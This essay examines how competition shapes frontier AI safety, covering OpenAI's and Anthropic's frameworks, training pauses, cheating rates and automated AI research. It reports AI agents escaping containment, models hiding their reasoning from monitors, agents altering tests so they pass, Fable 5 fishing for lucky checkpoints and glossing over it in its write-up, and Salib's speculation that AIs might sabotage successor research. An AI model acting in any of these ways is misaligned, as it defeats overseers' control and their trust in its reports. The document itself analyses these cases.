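OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

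The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

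Those conditions are stricter than Anthropic's footnote of the following month, but being more protective than a rival with weak safeguards is a low standard. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 30, OpenAI could go down to 31 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it. Several companies in turn can also argue truthfully that they each add little to a risk that others have already created.

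The clause does not pass the test on its own, because it only permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, and it did not mention doing so when it set out its safeguards for Astra in September 2026. The clause is better evidence of what OpenAI expected in April 2025, when it thought a rival was likely enough to release a dangerous model without protection that it wrote a rule for that case.

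In the same revision, OpenAI removed political persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Fortune described this as making a mandatory test for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. OpenAI did not mention rivals or cost in its explanation, so no competitive or financial motive for the change is documented.

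### Did testing get shorter?

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since releasing GPT-4, its main model of 2023. The framework partly supports these reports. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". It would run automated tests on every model the framework covers. From time to time, it would check those tests using slower methods, such as laboratory studies and probing by human experts.

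*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, interpreted this as heavier reliance on automated tests to speed up product development. Speed was plainly one of the reasons, so this comes close to being a trade of safety for speed, but the case lacks evidence that the tests became worse. An automated test can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. Repeating it for every release may catch changes that a single long study would miss, though it may also miss problems that only an expert would think to look for.

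Frequent testing can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, but in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid what it called "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to show the best it can do, and if testers skimp on it, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, but it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. The change was probably an improvement, even though it meant fewer tests.

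Competition can weaken testing even when nobody shortens a test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biology. It found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in, so even a well-run study can produce evidence about an outdated model. The same study would be more useful if the industry moved more slowly, whatever the companies' motives.

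### What employees and critics add

Published policies reveal little about what executives say in private, but interviews with staff might reveal more. In November 2026 Mills reported that several employees of frontier developers thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Some insiders believed researchers could fix the control problems in unreleased models, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only.

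Several of the problems that Mills' sources report are technical. They say some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or mislead their monitors about it. That makes safety work harder however fast a company moves. The employees' worry about incentives is that executives will choose profit despite these problems. This prediction deserves some weight because the employees know the executives, but it is not a report that anyone overruled a particular safety measure. The sources are anonymous, which protects them from retaliation but prevents outsiders from checking how close they were to the decisions.

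On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's main accusation is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

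The organisers also cited the removal of the pledge to pause, so their statement is largely a judgment on a case already counted above. Its thousand signatures show how badly that decision damaged trust in Anthropic. Anthropic's comments to Mills, published six days after the statement, are relevant to the same charge. A spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

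### Where the pressure comes from

A frontier developer uses the same kind of computer chips to serve customers, build more capable models and do safety work. Chip time spent on one is unavailable for the others, and usually only serving customers brings in money right away. Safety work therefore means giving up some immediate revenue or progress on more capable models, even when everyone at the company supports it.

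OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how much computing power a safety measure uses. After its agents escaped in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. At that rate, a company that monitored all its experiments could run about 83 for every 100 run by a competitor with the same chips and no monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. It has not said whether cost was the reason.

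A company owes rent and interest whether or not its next model is safe to release, which adds to the pressure to release it. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of the future spending promised by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips, compared with roughly $410 billion in 2025. These companies need AI revenue to cover that spending, and so do the AI developers who rent much of the space in their data centres.

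Yicai's *OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, which means it spent nearly $3 for every dollar it earned. Some investors were disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18 per cent since the previous quarter, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. A company losing this much money regularly needs new investors, and they will ask why its rival is growing faster.

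Anthropic now also has to answer to stock market investors. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it. Swings that large can make or lose fortunes for employees who own shares, and news of a delayed model can move the price. A disaster would move it too, so shareholders have some reason to want care, but Shavell's model implies that this reason stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

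All of this is evidence of motive, but a motive alone does not show that a company traded safety for speed or money. People who need money do not always do the wrong thing to get it. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training in the same summer that its investors complained about slow growth.

### When companies held back

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, was one of the victims of OpenAI's escaped agents in July. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

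Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a large training run but continued smaller runs, other research and work on products for customers. According to Liu, Altman said the delay would affect later releases but a new model would still arrive soon. OpenAI restarted the large run under stricter rules on 28 August. That run was probably training the more powerful model that OpenAI told reporters about in September.

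The best evidence that written rules affected behaviour is that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra that summer. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model.

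OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the right safeguards. OpenAI held back some of Astra's training and continued some of it under tighter controls. Whether this obeyed the rule depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which OpenAI also decided. Liu reports that some people online suspected marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and nobody outside the company could easily have checked.

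OpenAI stopped again the following month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, after an internal model got out of a restricted environment on 20 September. It also abandoned further training of that model and planned to start afresh with improved methods. Discarding a partly trained frontier model is expensive, so this is harder to dismiss as publicity than a two-week delay.

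Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape, whereas Anthropic acted before its product reached the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had broken out of a test environment and reached the open internet. One researcher learned of the escape when the model emailed him. Anthropic declined to put Mythos on general sale and gave access first to companies that defend computer systems, so that they could prepare for similar attacks.

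Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, contrasts this with OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019, which he thought looked like theatre because OpenAI had nothing to lose. In 2026 Anthropic had a fast-growing business selling AI to programmers and a fierce competitor in that market. In June it released a safer version, and an executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

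These cases show that AI companies sometimes give up time or money for safety. But the known delays lasted only two weeks to a few months, and none required a company to let a competitor take a lasting lead. A developer that learned its next model needed two more years of safety work would face a much harder choice, and there is no recorded example of a developer in that position.

### Do customers reward safety?

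Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many predictions about AI, argued in 2025 that unreliable products lose customers. If they are right, competition pushes companies towards at least some kinds of safety.

Astra illustrates both the strength and the limit of this argument. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding computer systems when a hacking exercise was too hard to solve honestly. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Customers benefit directly from that improvement. But OpenAI also warned that Astra's protections against misuse would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. These protections mainly benefit strangers who might otherwise be attacked, while customers face the interruptions, so a rival with weaker protections would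 be more pleasant to use.

Companies know about the tension between safety and commercial interests. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was to choose, among temporary safeguards that were all safe enough, whichever changed the customer's experience least. This is sensible as long as the company first decides what is safe enough, without being influenced by the wish to please customers.

Customers do care whether AI agents cheat on tasks, and figures from December 2026 show how much market pressure has done to fix this problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

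| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If customers enforced a minimum standard of honesty, developers would struggle to sell a model that cheats more than half the time. The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google has models near both ends of the range, so a developer's reputation for care does not explain the differences. Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper ones, and some buyers may accept more cheating for a lower price. The lowest rates are encouraging because they show that a company can build a leading model that rarely cheats.

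Buyers may not have had time to react. Gray Swan launched the tracker that same month, so they had no such comparison when they chose their models. The tracker's scenarios may also tempt models to cheat more than ordinary work does, and a model that cheats in half of them may cause little trouble when it sorts emails. Worse, customers may be unable to see the cheating. An agent that quietly alters a test so that its code appears to pass looks more capable than one that reports failure, so buyers will favor it until someone discovers the cheating.

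A company's reputation for safety is an uncertain guide to how its models behave. Anthropic has built its name on safety, but its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models, and that most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two sets of tests differed and covered different models, so they can't establish which company is safer, but they suggest that a customer who chose by brand alone could easily choose wrongly.

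Public measurements might change this. If large buyers refused any agent with a cheating rate above, say, 5 per cent, developers would have a commercial reason to meet that limit. They would also have a reason to train their models specifically for those 25 scenarios, so the testers would need to keep changing the scenarios.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety. It says that if one leading company adopts strong safeguards, its rivals will want to match them, and governments may later turn the best practices into law. The company calls this a "race to the top". When Anthropic announced its first safety policy in 2023, it hoped that if such policies became common, companies would have a competitive reason to solve safety problems, because they would have to solve them before they could build their next models.

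Companies did copy some of one another's safety practices, voluntarily at first. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies added filters to block help with biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledges that two of its reporting procedures parallel Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

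Governments deserve some of the credit, though. The White House obtained safety promises from leading developers in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, and companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A developer that expected regulation had good reason to write a framework whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic also admits that its danger thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others that action was urgent, and that the US government moved more slowly than it had hoped.

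Imitation can lower standards as well as raise them. By May 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor behaved worse. Nine months later, Anthropic, which had started the race to the top, gave up the promise it had once presented as its policy's most notable feature. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Companies have been more willing to publish safety frameworks than to be bound by them, as one would expect if obeying a framework can be harder than publishing one.

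The thesis also requires Anthropic to stay near the front so that rivals will follow its example, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. In most of the race models, another strong competitor makes disaster more likely. For the strategy to reduce the risk overall, Anthropic's influence on other companies' safeguards would have to outweigh that effect, and nobody has measured either one. Bau, who praised the decision to withhold Mythos, believes the strategy is working "at least so far", but he expects investors and national security officials to push for a quick end to such restraint.

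### The comparison nobody can make

Only the removal of Anthropic's pledge clearly passes the test, though the reports of shorter testing at OpenAI come close. Even so, Anthropic's own explanation does not establish what effect competition had, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without rivals. It might have kept the pledge, because it would have lost nothing by waiting. It might also have dropped it, because the thresholds would have been just as ambiguous and the highest security standard just as far out of reach.

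Evidence of restraint is also hard to interpret, because we don't know what companies would have done without competition. OpenAI might have paused for six months instead of two weeks. Or it might have had less money for safety research and less fear of losing customers to a company with a better reputation. Competition may also have exposed problems that a monopolist would have kept quiet.

When a manager quietly cancels a safety test or a dangerous experiment, the public record doesn't show it, so both lapses and good decisions go unseen. Companies that publish detailed promises are also easier to criticize, because outsiders can check whether they kept them. Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the evidence partly because they disclosed more, so the shortage of evidence about quieter developers doesn't show that they behave better.

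Anthropic's remaining promises could eventually provide a partial substitute for the missing comparison. The company has said that it will delay a very powerful model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has such a lead and pushes ahead without a strong case for safety, competition will not explain the decision. If it waits, then speeds up as soon as a competitor gets close, outsiders will be able to compare how the same company handled the same decision with and without a close rival.

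## Why would people push AI to improve itself?

In the older account of recursive self-improvement, an AI decides to improve itself because being more capable would help it reach its goal, and the improved version then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a chain of improvements in 1965. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any goal-seeking system would tend to improve itself, and Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, still gives this account, saying that AIs that can improve themselves "probably will" because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim.

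If that is right, human incentives matter mainly when somebody decides to build the first such system. But an AI might have good reasons to refuse to improve itself, and then it would do so only if people pushed it to.

### An AI with reason to hold back

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the usual reasons to think a highly capable AI would endanger people. It could have almost any goal, power and survival would be useful for most goals, and nobody knows how to align its goals with its makers' goals. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that an AI would face the same danger from any more capable AI it built. He uses words like "fear" only as shorthand for how such a system would act.

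His example is an AI that makes paper clips. Suppose it builds a stronger AI and gives it the same goal. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes, the two compete for the same metal, and the stronger one will probably win. A shared reward doesn't solve the problem, because a trained system often ends up pursuing something that was only correlated with the reward during training. The original AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, so if its successor learns to cast them instead, the original would consider that metal wasted.

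Researchers saw a small version of this when they rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarcer than chests. The AI learned to gather every key it could. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

An AI that modified itself would run the same risk as one that built a separate successor. Salib noted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, that if the change altered the AI's goals, the new version would not want to change back. Running on faster hardware would be safer for the AI because it would mostly leave its goals unchanged. But Salib thinks this might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, which people could discover.

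Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. It would pause only if it saw the risk before it could align a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks AIs will most likely see the risk before they can improve themselves, and solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument about risk, but only a few experts can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AIs that solved alignment before they could improve themselves would have no reason to pause. But that order is likely only if alignment is the easier problem, in which case people would probably solve it soon too.

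Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He thinks AIs might restrain one another better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show each other their code. They might also hold back human researchers by spoiling data, planting bugs or producing false results.

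### When people give the order

Salib concedes that people could override AIs' wishes and waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. In footnotes, he mentions two ways they might do this, both of which resemble what the industry now plans. One is to improve AI with systems that have no awareness of their own goals, which he calls a serious danger but places outside his argument. The other is to run millions of copies of a human-level AI and let them work together.

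A model wouldn't necessarily refuse to help build its successor, even though Salib plausibly argues that the successor could threaten it. GPT-4 could already explain this danger in 2023, but being able to explain a danger doesn't mean a model will act on it. A model also has nothing to protect unless it has lasting aims of its own. One that only tries to follow its developer's instructions, or that considers only its current task, will work on its successor when asked.

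Developers would also select against reluctant models. A model that refused to help build its successor would look faulty to a company, and engineers would probably retrain or replace it. The models that did the research would be those that did not object or that hid their objections.

Models already do some of this work. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety document does not mention this contribution. Such help suggests that developers can get a good deal of research out of models before there are AIs that can act on their own preferences. Salib's argument concerns those later AIs, so this doesn't refute it.

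### A published target

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, says the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It also reports that OpenAI has already reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When Pachocki predicted dates for both systems in 2025, The Information, a technology news outlet, described automated AI research as a long-standing holy grail for companies like OpenAI.

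OpenAI is also spending heavily on the idea. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By October, this had risen to $2,400, according to the company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 per researcher, although OpenAI does not pay its own list prices. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day.

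Anthropic has given a similar account of its own work. Its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026), although the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Axios reported in May that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at above 60 per cent. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes three scenarios from Anthropic, however, and the company considers the most likely to be that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of research.

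The aim has spread beyond these two companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese research organisation, has opened a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a forum post from 2025, claims that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can do this yet, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also calls self-improvement the goal of the leading laboratories. Outsiders' descriptions are weaker evidence than a company's own target, but sceptics and enthusiasts agree about the motive.

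Companies also give reasons other than profit. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make AI cheaper for everyone, strengthen defences against dangerous systems and help solve alignment. It also wrote that these benefits do not necessarily make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing, and admitted, "We do not yet know how to safely get all the way". Anthropic thinks the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause", according to Scientific American. Both companies have therefore attached conditions to pursuing self-improving AI, but each is also the main judge of whether it has met them.

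### What a developer gains

The most immediate return is cheaper research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $400 an hour. An AI agent can attempt it for $200, and the researcher then spends half an hour, or another $200, checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The table combines these invented costs with success rates that OpenAI reported for its agents.

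| Success rate | What OpenAI measured | Average cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | | $1,200 |
| 23% | Tasks that take a person two to four hours, March 2026 | $1,324 |
| 46% | The same length of task, October 2026 | $1,048 |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | $652 |
| 25% | Writing code that serves models to users | $1,300 |

With these costs, an agent pays for itself once it succeeds a third of the time. On the average two-to-four-hour task, OpenAI's agents would have wasted money in March but saved it by October. The company can profit without a complete artificial scientist, and each improvement makes the agents worth using on more kinds of task.

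Using better AI to build the next AI sooner can also widen a company's lead over its rivals. Suppose one company is six months behind another but otherwise identical, and each year's worth of progress halves the time needed for the next. The leader's first three years' worth of progress take 12 months, six months and three months. After 12 months, it is half a year's worth of progress ahead. After 21 months, it is a year and a half's worth ahead, although its rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. A customer comparing the two products would then see a much larger difference than before.

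In practice, progress may not compound like this. Ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computing power that no amount of skilled labour can replace. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, warn that the debate over how much progress would speed up rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

The best outside evidence of a real speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the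 benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to add to researchers' labour to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so doubling it would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, finding methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold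 gain, but self-reports are weak support for a calculation with this many assumptions.

A developer can also hide its gains through internal deployment, using a model inside the company before or instead of releasing it, though this gives up some revenue. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well have been good for safety, since publishing a shortcut would let everyone go faster. It also protected Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

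### How the same gains add danger

Faster research leaves less time for testing. Anthropic's biology trial was already too slow to keep up with new models. By the end of a six-month safety study, the newest models would be six months of progress ahead of the ones it tested. If research moved twice as fast, they would be ahead by as much progress as now takes a year.

Warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its filing to investors that autumn, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, which Cotra believes it has already met. A company that wants to keep going has some reason to interpret an ambiguous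 measurement as meaning that it still has time.

Automation also increases the reward for removing people from the process. Imagine a ten-day project in which researchers spend eight days doing the work and two checking it. Cutting the checks to half a day would shorten the project by 15 per cent. If agents did the eight days of work in one, the project would take three days, and the same cut would shorten it by half. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* makes the related point that the advantage of automating first gives companies "major incentives to take humans out of the loop".

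People at OpenAI already supervise more work than they could do themselves. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Attendance fell at the help sessions that several teams held for colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This frees experts for other work, but if agents deal with the failures, fewer experts may learn how a system fails.

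Relying on an AI agent's report is risky even when nobody has told the agent to mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had to invent a better training method. When they struggled, both repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

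If a developer accepted a result like that, it might build a useless or harmful method into its next model. That model might then help write the code, training material and tests for the one after it, and those tests could miss the same flaw. Clark expects that each version of Claude might eventually build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). No model yet builds its successor alone, so it is still a prediction that flaws would pass from version to version this way. Human researchers also pass on mistakes, but they usually work more slowly and explain their work to colleagues, who might notice the mistakes.

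Salib's argument also suggests that an AI with goals of its own might sabotage the work if people ordered it to build a successor, or secretly try to give the successor those same goals. Human pressure would then remove the pause he hoped for, but the AI would still have its reasons to resist.

Automated research could also make AI safer, as OpenAI hopes, if agents find ways to align models as quickly as they find ways to improve them. But much of METR's evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, and checking whether a model's goals match its makers' is harder than checking whether its code runs. If agents keep doing best where success is easy to measure, they may speed up capabilities more than safety, even at a company that divides its computing power fairly between the two.

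### How much of the work AI can do

Current agents are much better at engineering than at choosing and judging research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers. The papers had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

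The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agent had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It abandoned its most ambitious targets within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agent mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

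Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

In the Epoch AI test, the models had to match a training method that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye credited it with 15 per cent after adjusting for that, and even this seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

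Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training. Astra scored best by partly rebuilding it from memory, but neither fully solved the task. So besides lacking originality, the models had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew. The test covers only one method, so it can't establish how well agents would do across AI research.

These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, but the newest ones also have clear limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model, nor any of four others, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its real work tasks. In OpenAI's own data, which uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into more than sixty tasks, high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the company's agents write. Over six months, people had to step in at least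 once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is compatible with AI agents having weak research judgment. A good researcher who hands the coding and monitoring to an agent can try many more ideas, even if the agent would choose bad ones by itself. AI can therefore make researchers much more productive well before it can replace them.

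### Timing and motive

Forecasters disagree about when AI might be able to improve itself without human researchers. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks a naive reading puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Such extrapolations assume that AI's judgment will improve as quickly as its coding has. The failures in the Kirgis and Epoch AI experiments are a good reason to doubt this, and to doubt that any company is secretly close to doing without its researchers.

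They are a poor reason to expect many years of safety. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, adds that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A developer could therefore get close to full automation before outsiders, or even its own staff, agreed that it had. Shorter testing times and unchecked reports can do harm even earlier, while people are still in charge.

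Evidence of agents' limitations does not weaken the reasons for building better ones. So far, OpenAI's researchers have responded to unreliable agents by using far more of them. The motive would weaken if companies found that faster research brought little lasting advantage, perhaps because rivals copied each discovery or new ideas became too expensive.

When OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most dangerous model, in August, its staff found other uses for their chips. Over the following week, the computing power the company devoted to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models grew enough to make up about 85 per cent of the loss, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent, by OpenAI's figures. Some of that work may have been safer, but a limit on self-improvement that covered one model at a time would leave the company free to pursue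 the same goal with another.

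## Who would turn AI to harmful ends on purpose?

Some people who use AI models want to hurt others, and their motives affect how much damage they would choose to do. An extortionist needs victims who can still pay. A government that attacks a rival usually wants to survive and enjoy the advantage, and a politician who seizes power wants a working country to rule. The few people who want mass death for its own sake have no such reason to limit the damage, and they have failed mostly because killing on that scale is difficult.

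### A world that a few people could wreck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to make. If physics had let anyone build a bomb from household materials, Bostrom argues, some of the many people able to destroy a city would have done it.

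Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world has no dependable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

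Some technologies could lead to catastrophe even if nobody wanted one. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state attacked first. It might also let millions of people each gain a little from doing something that ruins everyone when they all do it.

The hypothesis is hard to test because a run of safe inventions is little evidence that the next one will be safe. Bostrom's possible remedies are also unattractive. They include surveillance thorough enough to catch a lone attacker in time, which he acknowledges a government could abuse. Protection against lone attackers could therefore make it easier for a dictator to do deliberate harm.

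### Which factor does AI change?

A rough way to think about the danger is to multiply four numbers:

successful attacks per year = people with access × share willing × share of the willing who are able × chance of success

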